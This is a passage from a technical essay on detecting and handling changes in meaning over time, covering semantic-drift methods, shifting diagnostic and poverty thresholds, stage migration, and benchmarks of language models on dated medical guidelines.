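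These theorems are about strings, so they don't establish that "planet" or "gene" changed because scientists were shortening their descriptions. One could test this historically by encoding what astronomers knew in 2005 and checking whether the shorter description puts Pluto with the icy bodies. The result might depend on the encoding, because no program can compute K in general. A system can compare only the best compressions it has found, and a better compressor could reverse the result. Hu's measure also counts any overlap between concepts as waste, but the overlap at nylon lets engineers connect two patches of "hardness".

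### Answering "Is A harder than B?"

Suppose a user submits the statement "Lead is harder than tyre rubber" and names no test. An answer could list the verdicts separately:

| Test | Result | "Lead is harder than tyre rubber" |
|---|---|---|
| Durometer | The point sinks further into the rubber | True |
| Dent left after pressing | The lead keeps a dent and the rubber springs back | False |
| Scratching with a fingernail | The nail marks the lead but not the rubber | False |
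| Rebound | The hammer bounces higher off the rubber | False |

The system should also warn the user that engineers don't normally use any one of these tests to compare a metal with a rubber. The statement isn't false just because three of the four tests go against it, and averaging the results into a probability of 0.25 would mean little, because the number of tests on the list is arbitrary. Unlike a term that only partially refers, "harder" can get a definite meaning here once the user chooses a test or explains why they are asking. Someone who wants a floor that heavy furniture won't mark permanently needs the test in the second row.

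Many queries can be answered without choosing between local uses. Diamond is harder than talc by any hardness test that suits both, so the system can return a probability close to 1 without asking which test the user meant. A workable rule is to calculate the probability for each suitable test, then report a single number if the probabilities nearly agree and list them if they don't.

Giving a separate verdict for each test also prevents a reasoning mistake. Within one test, if A is harder than B and B is harder than C, then A is harder than C, but if A beats B at scratching and B beats C at rebound, nothing follows about how A compares with C. A Scientist AI that used one variable for "A is harder than B" would mix these results, and checks for contradictions between its answers might expose the problem. Its developers could avoid it by recording the test with every measurement. When an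 old report compares the hardness of two steels without naming the test, the system would have to infer the most likely one from the date, the workshop and the purpose.

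## How is change of meaning detected and measured in text?

Engineers have documented their hardness tests, so a system that finds "hardness" in an old report has reason to check which test its author meant. Most words have no such documentation, and nobody could write it for every word in a large collection of records. Computational linguists try to detect semantic drift automatically by comparing how people used a word in different periods.

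### From words to vectors

Methods for detecting change of meaning in text rely on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Someone who reads "she poured the kvass over ice" can guess that kvass is a drink, because "milk" and "juice" occur in the same kind of sentence.

A word embedding turns a word's contexts into a vector, which is a list of numbers. One way to make an embedding is to count which words occur within, say, four words of the target in a large collection of text. Raw counts would be misleading because "the" occurs near almost everything, so researchers compare each count with what chance would produce:

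PPMI(w, c) = max(log [p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c))], 0)

Here p(w, c) is the probability of finding the words w and c near each other, and p(w) and p(c) are the probabilities of finding each word on its own. If "butter" occurs near "bread" 100 times as often as it would by chance, its entry in the vector for "bread" is log 100. The full vector has an entry for every context word, often tens of thousands, and a standard procedure compresses it to a few hundred numbers. The program word2vec produces similar vectors by training a small neural network to predict which words occur near a given word.

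Words with similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Cosine distance is 1 minus this cosine.

### Aligning two periods

In *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (2016), Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky trained a separate set of word vectors on text from each decade, using six collections in English, French, German and Chinese. Two such sets cannot be compared directly, because training determines the angles between word vectors but not the direction of the axes. One set must first be rotated to align with the other, just as a map with south at the top must be turned to match one with north at the top.

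The best turn is the solution to the orthogonal Procrustes problem:

R = arg min ‖QW₁ − W₂‖, over all Q with QᵀQ = I

The columns of W₁ and W₂ are the vectors of the same words in the earlier and later periods. The condition QᵀQ = I allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve the angles between words. R is the one that brings the earlier vectors closest to the later ones overall. The change score of a word with vectors w₁ and w₂ is then

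1 − cos(Rw₁, w₂).

"Broadcast" once meant scattering seed, and from about 1920 it came to mean transmitting by radio. Suppose each word's vector had only two numbers, and comparing the vectors across the whole vocabulary showed that the later axes were rotated a quarter turn from the earlier ones.

| Word | Earlier vector | Earlier vector after the turn | Later vector | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
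| seed | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| message | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| broadcast | (0.96, 0.28) | (−0.28, 0.96) | (−0.96, 0.28) | 0.46 |

Without the turn, "seed" would have a distance of 1 from its own earlier vector, although its meaning has not changed. After the turn, only "broadcast" has moved, from near "seed" to near "message". The method assumes that most words keep their meanings, because those words determine the turn.

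Hamilton and colleagues tested the procedure on 28 shifts that linguists had already documented. With word2vec and the largest English collection, it got the direction of every shift right. They then used it to find the ten words that had changed most in English fiction between the 1900s and the 1990s, and judged seven to be real changes. "Wanting", for example, had moved from "lacking" to "wishing". "Romance" was on the list only because some scanned covers carried advertisements.

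### Two proposed laws

The same study proposed two laws. According to the law of conformity, frequent words change more slowly. According to the law of innovation, words with more senses change faster than equally frequent words with fewer. Together they say that

rate of change ∝ f^β × d^γ,

where f is a word's frequency and d measures how varied its contexts are, as a substitute for counting its senses. Across the collections, β lay between −1.24 and −0.30 and γ between 0.08 and 0.53. If β were −0.5, a word 100 times as frequent as another would change a tenth as fast.

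In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017) tested whether the laws also appear where no meaning can have changed. They shuffled short passages of English fiction from 1900 to 1999 among the decades, so that each decade's sample held the same mixture. The correlation between frequency and measured change was −0.748 in the genuine texts and −0.747 in the shuffled ones. In a statistical model that also allowed for differences between individual words, frequency explained 67 per cent of the variation in measured change in the genuine texts and 56 per cent in the shuffled ones. Adding the number of senses raised the figure for the genuine texts only to 68 per cent.

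The main cause was noise, because a rare word's vector depends on few examples and so differs from one sample to the next even when the word's meaning stays the same. Compressing the vectors made this worse by distorting rare words more than frequent ones. Hamilton and colleagues had chosen word2vec partly to avoid this problem, but Dubossarsky and colleagues reported similar results with it. They concluded that the effects may be real but are much smaller than the 2016 study suggested.

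Later results are mixed. *Word Embeddings* (2020) argues that averaging over several aligned samples removes much of the noise, after which genuine and shuffled texts give clearly different results. *Words are Malleable* (2017) found the frequency effect between Labour and Conservative speeches in the British parliament, even though both sets came from the Thatcher years. *How COVID-19 Is Changing Our Language* (2021) found the reverse in tweets about COVID-19, where the most frequently used words had shifted most. Neither law is reliable enough to predict which words in a query have changed.

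### One vector for each occurrence

A single vector per period mixes all of a word's senses. Language models such as BERT produce a separate vector for each occurrence based on the rest of the sentence, so "plane" gets different vectors in "the plane landed" and "a vertical plane". BERT is an encoder, a model that uses the words on both sides of the target word.

Researchers can average the vectors for each period and compare the averages, which gives the prototype distance. They can also sort the vectors into clusters, treat each cluster as a sense and compare how common the senses are. A third option is the average pairwise distance, which compares every earlier occurrence a with every later occurrence b:

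APD = (sum of δ(a, b) over all pairs) / (n₁ × n₂)

Here δ is the cosine distance, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of occurrences in the two periods. In *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) proposed two alternatives. The first, average minimum distance, matches each occurrence with the nearest one in the other period and averages the distances in both directions. The second is a one-to-one version, in which no two occurrences can share a match.

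These measures can disagree sharply. Suppose a word has two senses, A and B, and ten recorded occurrences in each period. The distance between two occurrences is 0 if they have the same sense and 1 if they don't.

| Senses, earlier → later | Average pairwise | Prototype | Average minimum | One-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 A and 5 B → 5 A and 5 B | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 A → 9 A and 1 B | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
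| 9 A and 1 B → 1 A and 9 B | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.80 |

The word in the first row has not changed, but its average pairwise distance is higher than that of the word in the second row, which has gained a sense. The average minimum distance detects the new sense but not the reversal in the third row, because both senses exist in both periods. The two directions of the average minimum distance are also informative separately. In the second row, every earlier occurrence has a perfect match among the later ones, but one in ten later occurrences has no match among the earlier ones, which suggests that the word gained a sense without losing one.

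### A shared test and its faults

To compare methods, researchers need words whose changes in meaning human readers have judged. The most widely used set comes from the competition described in *SemEval-2020 Task 1* (2020). The set covers 37 English words, 48 German, 40 Latin and 31 Swedish, with texts from two periods for each language. The English texts date from 1810–1860 and 1960–2010.

Annotators read pairs of sentences containing the same word and rated how closely related its two uses were. The organisers turned the ratings into a graph, with uses as points and ratings as links, and a program grouped the points into senses. The organisers then compared each word's senses in the two periods. One task was to decide whether a word had gained or lost a sense, and the other was to rank the words by how much the frequencies of their senses had changed.

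A word can score high on one task and low on the other. The German *Eintagsfliege* means both a mayfly and a passing fad. It neither gained nor lost a sense between the two periods, but the frequencies of these senses changed greatly.

The annotation took about 1,000 hours and cost roughly €20,000. Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, nevertheless found serious faults in the result:

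- **Senses.** The test treats senses as separate items, though many uses fall between two senses and meanings often change gradually. The German noun *Seminar* counts as unchanged, but Phan-Tat and colleagues found that it had shifted from a university department towards a course.
- **Texts.** In 100 lines of the earlier Swedish texts they counted 212 scanning errors. In the English texts, software had labelled some verbs as nouns, so "without landing" became an example of the noun "land".
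- **Size.** With only 37 English words, an accuracy of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

*Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (2021) adds that the competitors' texts included both uses that annotators had judged and uses they had not. A system could therefore describe its texts correctly and still fail to match the official answer.

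### Current results

The usual score for the ranking task is Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if a system's ranking matches the annotators' and about 0 if the two are unrelated. XL-LEXEME, the strongest encoder, was further trained to judge whether a word has the same sense in two sentences.

| Method | English | German | Latin | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XL-LEXEME | 0.757 | 0.877 | −0.056 | 0.754 |
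| Grammatical contexts | 0.277 | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.162 |
| Semantic frames | 0.306 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Simple word counts | 0.022 | 0.216 | 0.359 | −0.022 |

Goworek and Dubossarsky compressed XL-LEXEME's vectors and matched occurrences one to one, which raised its average score across seven languages to 0.694, compared with 0.635 using the average pairwise distance. General multilingual encoders without XL-LEXEME's special training scored about 0.35 with the usual measures and 0.53 with the new method.

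The methods in the middle rows are weaker but easier to inspect. In *Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles*, Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026) recorded which words stand in each grammatical relation to the target word. For "plane", the adjectives "horizontal" and "vertical" became rarer while "military" and "American" became more common, so a reader can see that the aircraft sense has grown. *Grammatical Profiling for Semantic Change Detection* (2021) used a related approach based on grammatical features alone.

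The same group used semantic frames to detect changes in meaning in *ReFRAME or Remain* (Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues, 2026). A frame is a typical situation with its roles, such as a sale with a buyer, a seller and goods. Over time, "plane" appeared more often in frames for selling and departing, and less often in frames for parts and wholes.

The benchmark is too small to rank these two methods. The formula from *Evaluating the Evaluator* gives the frame method's score of 0.306 a 95 per cent interval of about −0.02 to 0.57. The interval for XL-LEXEME's English score is about 0.57 to 0.87, so its lead is probably not due to chance.

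Researchers can also ask a chatbot directly whether a word means the same thing in two passages. Zichert and Simons (2026), in *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts*, report that encoders did better than prompted ChatGPT, especially on fine distinctions over short periods. By contrast, Aloraini and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *The BD-LSC Dataset*, found that GPT-4o, given a few worked examples, was the best system overall for words with both slang and standard senses. But every system scored only about 0.5 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare senses the same weight as common ones. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so these results probably understate what current models can do. Simons, Zichert and Wüthrich (2025), in *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science*, warn of a more lasting problem, that models trained mainly on recent text may flatten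 historical language. This is one reason to train some models only on old texts.

### "Virtual" in a century of physics

Few of the benchmark's words are scientific terms, but Zichert and Wüthrich (2024), in *Tracing the Development of the Virtual Particle Concept Using Semantic Change Detection*, applied these methods to the word "virtual" in physics. Virtual particles occur only in the intermediate stages of a process, where no detector can observe them, and their energy and mass are not related in the way an observed particle's are. Physicists use virtual particles to explain forces, but philosophers disagree about whether the particles are real.

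Zichert and Wüthrich searched nearly 700,000 articles published in eight *Physical Review* journals between 1924 and 2022, and found 126,540 occurrences of "virtual" in 41,786 of them. They trained BERT further on these texts and extracted a vector for each occurrence. To see whether the main meaning had changed, they compared each year's average vector with the previous year's, and also compared how the occurrences were spread over clusters.

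They measured the variety of uses by the average distance between occurrences in the same year, and by the normalised entropy of the clusters:

η = −(Σ pₙ log pₙ) / log N

Here pₙ is the share of occurrences in cluster n, and N is the number of clusters. The entropy is 0 if all occurrences fall into one cluster and 1 if they are spread evenly across all N. With ten clusters, an even split between two of them gives about 0.3.

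The main meaning fluctuated strongly until about 1950 and then became more stable, apart from a small peak in the early 1980s that came mostly from nuclear physics. This timing fits Richard Feynman's publication in 1949 of the diagrams that made virtual particles a standard tool. Meanwhile, the variety of uses grew, and the entropy has stayed at about 0.8 or more since the 1950s.

As a check, Zichert and Wüthrich used grammatical analysis to find which nouns "virtual" modified. The figures are each noun's share of all such uses in the decade.

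| Decade | Most common nouns after "virtual" |
|---|---|
| 1920s | cathode (23%), orbit (14%), oscillator (12%) |
| 1930s | height (22%), level (18%), state (9%) |
| 1950s | photon (11%), state (10%), meson (9%) |
| 1970s | photon (21%), state (11%), excitation (5%) |
| 2010s | photon (12%), state (7%), correction (4%) |

The nouns support the claim that the dominant use settled after 1950. The vector scores are weaker evidence, because only 384 of the articles date from before 1950. An average of a few vectors varies more from year to year than an average of thousands, so the scores would probably have fluctuated less after 1950 even if the meaning had not settled. Zichert and Wüthrich tested for chance by shuffling occurrences between neighbouring years, and found significant shifts in almost every interval. This shows that the years differ, but not that the early shifts were larger. A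 better test would be to draw equally small samples from the later decades and check whether their scores fluctuate as much as the early ones.

The growing variety is also hard to interpret. "Virtual photon" and "virtual state" can fall into different clusters even if "virtual" means the same in both. Variety rose sharply in the 1990s, when *Physical Review E* added new fields to the collection. The study leaves out the German-language journals in which much of early quantum theory appeared. Zichert and Wüthrich also removed all formulas, because no established tool can analyse them, so the study could miss a change in how physicists calculated with virtual particles if they kept describing them in much the same words.

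### When contexts and meanings come apart

A word's contexts can change without its meaning changing, because people have a new reason to mention it. In the fiction Hamilton and colleagues studied, "male" was among the words whose contexts changed most because writers had begun to discuss gender equality. When they used all kinds of books, scientific terms dominated the list because the mix of books was different in the later part of the collection. Goworek and Dubossarsky cite a 2025 study by Umarova and colleagues, who applied detection systems to whole vocabularies and found that many high scores reflected a change of topic or field.

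New beliefs have the same effect. After doctors discovered in the 1980s that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers, "ulcer" began to appear near "antibiotic", though the word still applied to the same sores. Embeddings record something like Field's conceptual roles, so a change of belief can move them even when reference stays the same.

Methods that track the words around a term can also miss a real change in meaning. This is more dangerous for a question-answering system than a false alarm, because the system gets no warning. British newspapers kept using "billion" next to "pounds" and "budget" after the word's official meaning changed in 1974. A new threshold for hypertension can reclassify millions of people while doctors continue to write that hypertension raises the risk of stroke. A concept can also change by acquiring a new word, as when chemists replaced "dephlogisticated air" with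 "oxygen". Zichert and Simons warn that words capture only part of a scientific concept, which also depends on instruments, diagrams and formulas.

A drift score is therefore most useful as a sign that a word needs investigating. The system could first shuffle the dates of its records to see how high the word scores by chance. If the real score is clearly higher, the system could pick out the old occurrences that have no close modern match, look for definitions from the same period and calculate a separate answer for each sense it finds, as with the different tests of hardness. It should leave the score out of this calculation, because a cosine distance of 0.46 does not mean a 46 per cent chance that the meaning has changed. For terms that a committee or government defines, such as "planet" and "billion", the system should look up the dated definitions even when the score is close to zero.

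## How much do answers move when a threshold is redrawn?

A system can learn from a dated definition which threshold applied when an author used a word, but not how much difference the threshold makes. When doctors lower the threshold for hypertension, only people with blood pressures between the new and old thresholds change status, so the effect on an answer depends on how many of them there are.

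### The share beyond a cut-off

Suppose people count as having a condition when some measurement x is at least c. Let f(x) be the density of the measurement, which is the height of the curve that shows how common each value is. The prevalence, or share of people with the condition, is the area under the curve from c upwards:

P(c) = ∫ f(x) dx, for x from c to infinity

Lowering the cut-off by a small amount δ adds a thin strip to that area:

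P(c − δ) − P(c) ≈ f(c) × δ

In an invented population, systolic blood pressure, the upper number in a reading, follows a normal curve with a mean of 125 millimetres of mercury and a standard deviation of 18. About 20 per cent of people are at or above a cut-off of 140, which is 0.83 standard deviations above the mean. Lowering the cut-off to 130, which is 0.28 standard deviations above the mean, raises that share to about 39 per cent.

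Near 140, lowering the cut-off by 1 mm Hg adds about 1.6 percentage points to the prevalence. Near 130 it adds about 2.1 points, because more people have pressures close to the mean. Multiplying 1.6 by ten gives an increase of 16 points for a shift from 140 to 130, but the true increase is 19, so the approximation is good only for small shifts. In the tail of the curve, lowering the cut-off from 180 to 170 would add only half a percentage point, yet it would multiply the number of patients by more than five.

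If the cut-off stayed at 140 and everyone's pressure rose by 10 mm Hg, prevalence would also rise from 20 to 39 per cent, so a reader could not tell from the two figures alone whether the cut-off or people's blood pressure had changed. A small measurement error has the same effect as a small change in the cut-off. In this population, a device that read 1.5 mm Hg too low would understate prevalence by about 3 percentage points at a cut-off of 130.

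### Hypertension

The invented figures are close to real ones. *Shifting Thresholds* (Metlock, Nriagu and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean systolic pressure of 123.3 and a standard deviation of 16.9 for US adults aged 30 to 79. In 2017 the two main US heart associations lowered the threshold for hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80. The second number is the diastolic pressure, measured between heartbeats, and reaching either number counts as hypertension. The associations' 2025 revision of their guideline kept these criteria, according to the American College of Cardiology's *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025).

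*Trends in Blood Pressure Control among US Adults With Hypertension* (Hardy, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024) applied both thresholds to the same national survey. It also counted anyone taking blood pressure medication as having hypertension.

| US adults, 2021–2023, adjusted for age | Threshold 140/90 | Threshold 130/80 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with hypertension | 32.0% | 46.2% |
| Share of those with hypertension whose pressure is below the threshold | 51.1% | 23.0% |

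Only 15.8 per cent of adults had a reading of 140/90 or more, so about half of the 32.0 per cent qualified only because they were taking medication. The second row falls so far partly because the people added by the lower threshold are not taking medication and have readings of at least 130/80, so none of them are below it. It also falls because some patients whose medication keeps them in the 130s no longer count as controlled.

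How far an answer moves depends on the query. "More than 40 per cent of US adults have hypertension" should get a probability near 0 at the old threshold and near 1 at the new one, while "More than a quarter of US adults have hypertension" should get a probability near 1 at both. "This patient has hypertension" changes from false to true for an untreated patient with a pressure of 135/85, but is true at both thresholds for a patient at 150/95.

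Comparing figures based on different definitions can create an apparent trend. Hardy and colleagues put the prevalence in 2013–2014 at 32.8 per cent with the old threshold. Comparing that with the 46.2 per cent for 2021–2023, which uses the new threshold, suggests a rise of 13 points in under ten years. With the same threshold for both periods, the prevalence fell by 0.8 points or rose by 1.1, depending on which threshold is used.

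European doctors have not followed the American change. *European Hypertension Guidelines* reports that both the European Society of Hypertension and the European Society of Cardiology keep the threshold at 140/90, though they name the lower ranges differently. A pressure of 135/85 therefore has three names:

| Guideline | Category for 135/85 |
|---|---|
| United States | Stage 1 hypertension |
| European Society of Hypertension | High-normal blood pressure |
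| European Society of Cardiology | Elevated blood pressure |

The American guideline also has an "elevated" category, but it covers only systolic pressures from 120 to 129 with a diastolic pressure below 80. A user who asks about hypertension in 2026 could mean either threshold, so choosing the term's current meaning over its original one does not determine the answer.

The choice of threshold can even affect whether hypertension seems to be increasing. Ballena-Caicedo and Vera-Ponce (2026), in *Trends in the hypertension care cascade under dual guideline criteria in Peru*, analysed yearly surveys of 238,738 adults in all. From 2014 to 2024, age-adjusted prevalence grew by an average of 0.88 per cent a year by the European threshold, which could be chance, and by 1.92 per cent a year by the American one, which probably was not. That alone does not prove that the two trends differ, but there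 is better evidence in the group between the thresholds with no earlier diagnosis, which grew by 2.88 per cent a year.

Estimates of hypertension prevalence vary somewhat even at the same threshold. The National Center for Health Statistics' *Hypertension Prevalence, Awareness, Treatment, and Control Among Adults Age 18 and Older* (2024) gives 47.7 per cent, using the same survey and 130/80 threshold as Hardy and colleagues. The CDC, the US public health agency, gives 44.5 per cent. The first figure is for adults at their actual ages, and the second is adjusted to a younger standard population. Hardy and colleagues' 46.2 per cent uses another age standard. They also added 1.5 mm Hg to the systolic readings and subtracted 1.3 from the diastolic ones to match the mercury instruments of earlier surveys.

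The 2025 guideline did change who should take medication. For many people with stage 1 hypertension, the advice depends on their estimated ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. The guideline replaced the equations that estimate this risk and lowered the cut-off from 10 to 7.5 per cent. The new equations generally give lower risks, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. Metlock and colleagues found that the share of adults eligible for medication rose from 36.4 to 36.6 per cent. The guideline now also recommends treating lower-risk adults whose blood pressure stays high after they change their diet and habits, but that count leaves them out. *Implications of the 2025 AHA/ACC high blood pressure guidelines* lists this recommendation among the changes that could materially expand treatment.

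### Obesity

Doctors usually define obesity as a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or more, where BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. In January 2025 a commission set up by the journal *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology* proposed a different definition. According to *From Body Mass Index to Biology*, a person with a BMI of at least 30 counts as obese under this definition only if they also have a large waist measurement or waist ratio. A person with a lower BMI can qualify with two such measurements. The commission divides obesity into clinical obesity, in which excess fat has damaged organs or limited daily life, and preclinical obesity, in which it has done neither.

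This is still a reformed reading, since most official statistics go by BMI. Researchers have applied it to existing data, with very different results. *Implications of a New Obesity Definition Among the All of Us Cohort* used data from a large US research programme of volunteers. Of 301,026 participants, 68.6 per cent had obesity by the new definition and 36.1 per cent had clinical obesity. About a quarter of all participants (77,911 people) had obesity by the new definition although their BMI was in the normal or overweight range.

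*Unpacking adiposity*, a review, describes a study of 8,037 adults in the US national survey that found clinical obesity in only 9.7 per cent. Differences between the two samples are unlikely to fully explain the gap, because the age patterns are opposite. Among the volunteers, clinical obesity rose from 8.5 per cent of those under 30 to 54.4 per cent of those aged 70 or more. In the national survey, it was most common between 20 and 39. A more likely cause is that researchers in the two studies counted different health problems as signs of organ damage. The commission's definition covers many organs, and no survey tests them all.

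Even the direction of the change depends on how researchers apply the definition. *The impact of the Lancet Commission definition of obesity on its prevalence*, a study of East Asians, counted only people who met the lower BMI cut-off of 25 used for Asian populations and also had a large waist, so it could only remove people from the group defined by BMI alone. *Operational Approach to the Lancet 2025 Obesity Framework in Mexican Adults* also included people with a BMI below 30, who made up nearly a quarter of those with clinical obesity. It found preclinical obesity in 30.9 per cent of adults and clinical obesity in 19.6 per cent.

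A headline can also report only the preclinical or only the clinical half of the definition. *Prevalence of pre-clinical and clinical obesity in adults* pooled surveys from 56 countries and found that clinical obesity was less common than obesity by BMI. If a user asks how common obesity is "by the Lancet definition", the system has to specify whether its answer includes preclinical obesity. In the All of Us data, that choice alone changes the answer by more than 30 percentage points.

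### Extreme poverty

In June 2025 the World Bank raised its extreme poverty line from $2.15 to $3.00 a day. Its estimate of the number of people below the line in 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million, or from 9.0 to 10.5 per cent of the world's population. The claim that fewer than 10 per cent of people lived in extreme poverty in 2022 was therefore true by the old figures but is false by the new ones. The bank made two other changes at the same time, so the new line alone may not explain the whole increase.

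The first change was in the price data. The old line used 2017 prices and the new one uses 2021 prices, both in international dollars, which adjust for what money buys in each country. US inflation alone would have raised $2.15 to about $2.38, so part of the increase reflects inflation rather than a higher standard. The new data also changed estimates of how much a rupee or a naira buys, which raises or lowers households' measured consumption even if what they consume stays the same.

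The line also rose in real terms. The bank bases it on the national poverty lines of low-income countries, and several of them had raised theirs.

The third change was new survey data, above all from India, where interviewers had begun asking about some purchases over the past week instead of the past month. People forget less over a week, so they report consuming more. India had tried both kinds of question in 2011–2012. At the line the bank used then, $1.90 a day, the poverty rate was about 21 per cent with the old questions and 12 per cent with the new ones.

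In the formula, a new line moves the cut-off c, while new prices and surveys change the curve f. The higher line added people to the count and the new Indian data removed many, so the increase of 125 million is a net figure. The changes are also connected, because countries whose surveys begin to record more consumption often raise their national poverty lines to match, and the bank uses those lines to set its own.

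Isolating the effect of the line requires holding the data fixed. In India's 2022–2023 survey, the poverty rate is 2.3 per cent at $2.15 and 5.3 per cent at $3.00. None of this 3-point difference comes from the new questions, though it still includes the change in prices. Even a full set of such comparisons would not give each change a unique share of the total, because the effect of raising the line is the number of people between the two lines, and that number depends on whether one counts them in the old data or the new.

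### Stage migration

Redrawing a threshold also changes the averages on both sides of it. Suppose 1,000 people have 38 strokes over ten years. The 600 with systolic pressures below 130 have 12, the 200 between 130 and 139 have 8, and the 200 at 140 or above have 18.

| Stroke rate | Cut-off at 140 | Cut-off at 130 |
|---|---|---|
| People without hypertension | 20 of 800 (2.5%) | 12 of 600 (2.0%) |
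| People with hypertension | 18 of 200 (9.0%) | 26 of 400 (6.5%) |
| Everyone | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) |

Lowering the cut-off reduces the stroke rate in both groups, although it prevents no strokes. The people who change groups have a stroke rate of 4 per cent, which is higher than the average of the group they leave and lower than the average of the group they join. Both averages fall whenever this is true.

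Doctors call this stage migration, because it often happens when they sort cancers into stages. In 1985 the American physician Alvan Feinstein and two colleagues compared lung cancer patients treated in 1977 with patients treated between 1953 and 1964. Survival was better in the 1977 group, both overall and within each stage. But that group had been examined with newer scans, which found small tumours elsewhere in the body, so some patients who would previously have been classed as early-stage were classed as late-stage. When Feinstein and his colleagues grouped patients by their symptoms, which the scans could not affect, survival in the two periods was similar.

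A system that pools studies from before and after such a change could conclude that treatment had improved when only the classification had changed. The change can also affect whether a claim about risk is true. In the table, people with hypertension are 3.6 times as likely to have a stroke as other people at the old cut-off and 3.25 times as likely at the new one, so "Hypertension makes a stroke at least 3.5 times as likely" is true only at the old cut-off. The overall rate is a useful check because reclassification can't alter it as long as the total includes the same people.

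### Language models and dated criteria

A user might try to avoid these problems by stating which year's guideline to follow. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can follow such an instruction. Its benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, has 721 multiple-choice questions drawn from successive versions of medical guidelines. Each question offers the current recommendation, an older one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". The researchers first asked for the current guideline's answer, then changed the year in the question to the older guideline's year.

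The tests covered GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the open GPT-OSS-20B, and models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, MedGemma and OLMo families. The models' accuracy on the older versions was 25 to 54 per cent of their accuracy on the current ones. Some models also answered with access to one of two search toolsets, ToolUniverse or Biomni.

| Model and tools | Current guideline | Older guideline |
|---|---|---|
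| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

On older guidelines, GPT-4.1 scored little better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing among the four options other than "I don't know". Search tools changed the scores by between −3 and +14 points. Every score on older guidelines improved, and both losses were on current guidelines. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the model retrieved the right guideline along with conflicting documents.

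Guan and colleagues suggest that training may make models forget older advice. The models may instead know it but ignore the year in the question, and the scores do not show which explanation is right. A second test asked whether a model agreed with the old and new recommendations in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from one to the other at about the right date in only 3.6 per cent of cases. The test is strict because each switch takes 54 answers to establish. A model that was right 98 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get all 54 right in only about a third of cases.

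DriftMedQA, an earlier benchmark, tests whether models reject bad advice. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*. They paired each of 195 current recommendations on HIV and diabetes with an "outdated" version and had language models build 4,290 patient scenarios around the pairs. GPT-4o endorsed the current advice in 90 per cent of cases but rejected the outdated advice in only about 40 per cent. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 92 and 28 per cent. The other models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-2-27B and a Mistral model that the paper calls Ministral-8B in one place and Mixtral-8x7B in another.

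The researchers wrote the outdated versions instead of taking them from old guidelines, so DriftMedQA tests whether a model detects altered recommendations, not its knowledge of past medical advice. A model that agreed with everything would score 100 per cent on current advice and 0 on outdated advice, and the two models most inclined to endorse advice tended towards this pattern. Giving models the current guidelines made two of the smaller ones more likely to accept contradictory advice. Combining the guidelines with further training that rewarded current advice reduced contradictions in every model that received both.

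Newer models may do better, and both benchmarks deal mostly with changes in treatment, not in what a diagnosis means. Still, the TempoMed-Bench results are a reason not to assume that a system has applied an old criterion just because the query names its year. The system should retrieve the criterion and show it with the answer.

### What a prevalence answer has to state

Someone who receives a figure for the prevalence of hypertension should be able to tell what would count as the same measurement elsewhere. The answer therefore needs to include:

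- the threshold, the guideline it comes from and any other way to qualify, such as taking medication (in the US survey) or ever having had a diagnosis (in the Peruvian study)
- the population, the dates and any adjustment for age
- the method of measurement, since the US survey takes readings on a single visit while guidelines recommend averaging over two or more
- the margin of error.

For example, a system could answer that between August 2021 and August 2023, 47.7 per cent of non-pregnant US adults (not adjusted for age) had a blood pressure of at least 130/80 on a single visit or were taking medication to lower it. It should add that the figure would be roughly 14 percentage points lower at 140/90, the threshold in European guidelines.

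A world model can give both figures if it represents the distribution of blood pressure and medication use in the population. If it has only a variable for "has hypertension", it cannot calculate one figure from the other. The CDC's *Hypertension Prevalence Among Adults Aged 18 and Over* could give a prevalence of 47.0 per cent for 1999–2000 by the 2017 definition because the survey had kept the original readings. For obesity, the model would need to represent how BMI, waist size and organ damage occur together, because separate figures for each do not show how many people meet all three criteria.

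## How should old claims be read when evidence from different eras is pooled?

Suppose an astronomer in 1950 says Pluto is a planet and another in 2020 says it isn't. Each is right about such claims 90 per cent of the time, and a system starts with a probability of 50 per cent. If the system treats both claims as evidence about one variable, "Pluto is a planet", the 1950 claim multiplies the odds by 9 and the 2020 claim divides them by 9, so the probability stays at 50 per cent. If it keeps a separate variable for each dated sense, the probability that Pluto is a planet is 90 per cent in the 1950 sense and 10 per cent in the 2020 sense.

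The 50 per cent doesn't reflect real doubt, since the two astronomers could agree on every fact about Pluto. More evidence doesn't help, as the table shows for sources with independent errors.

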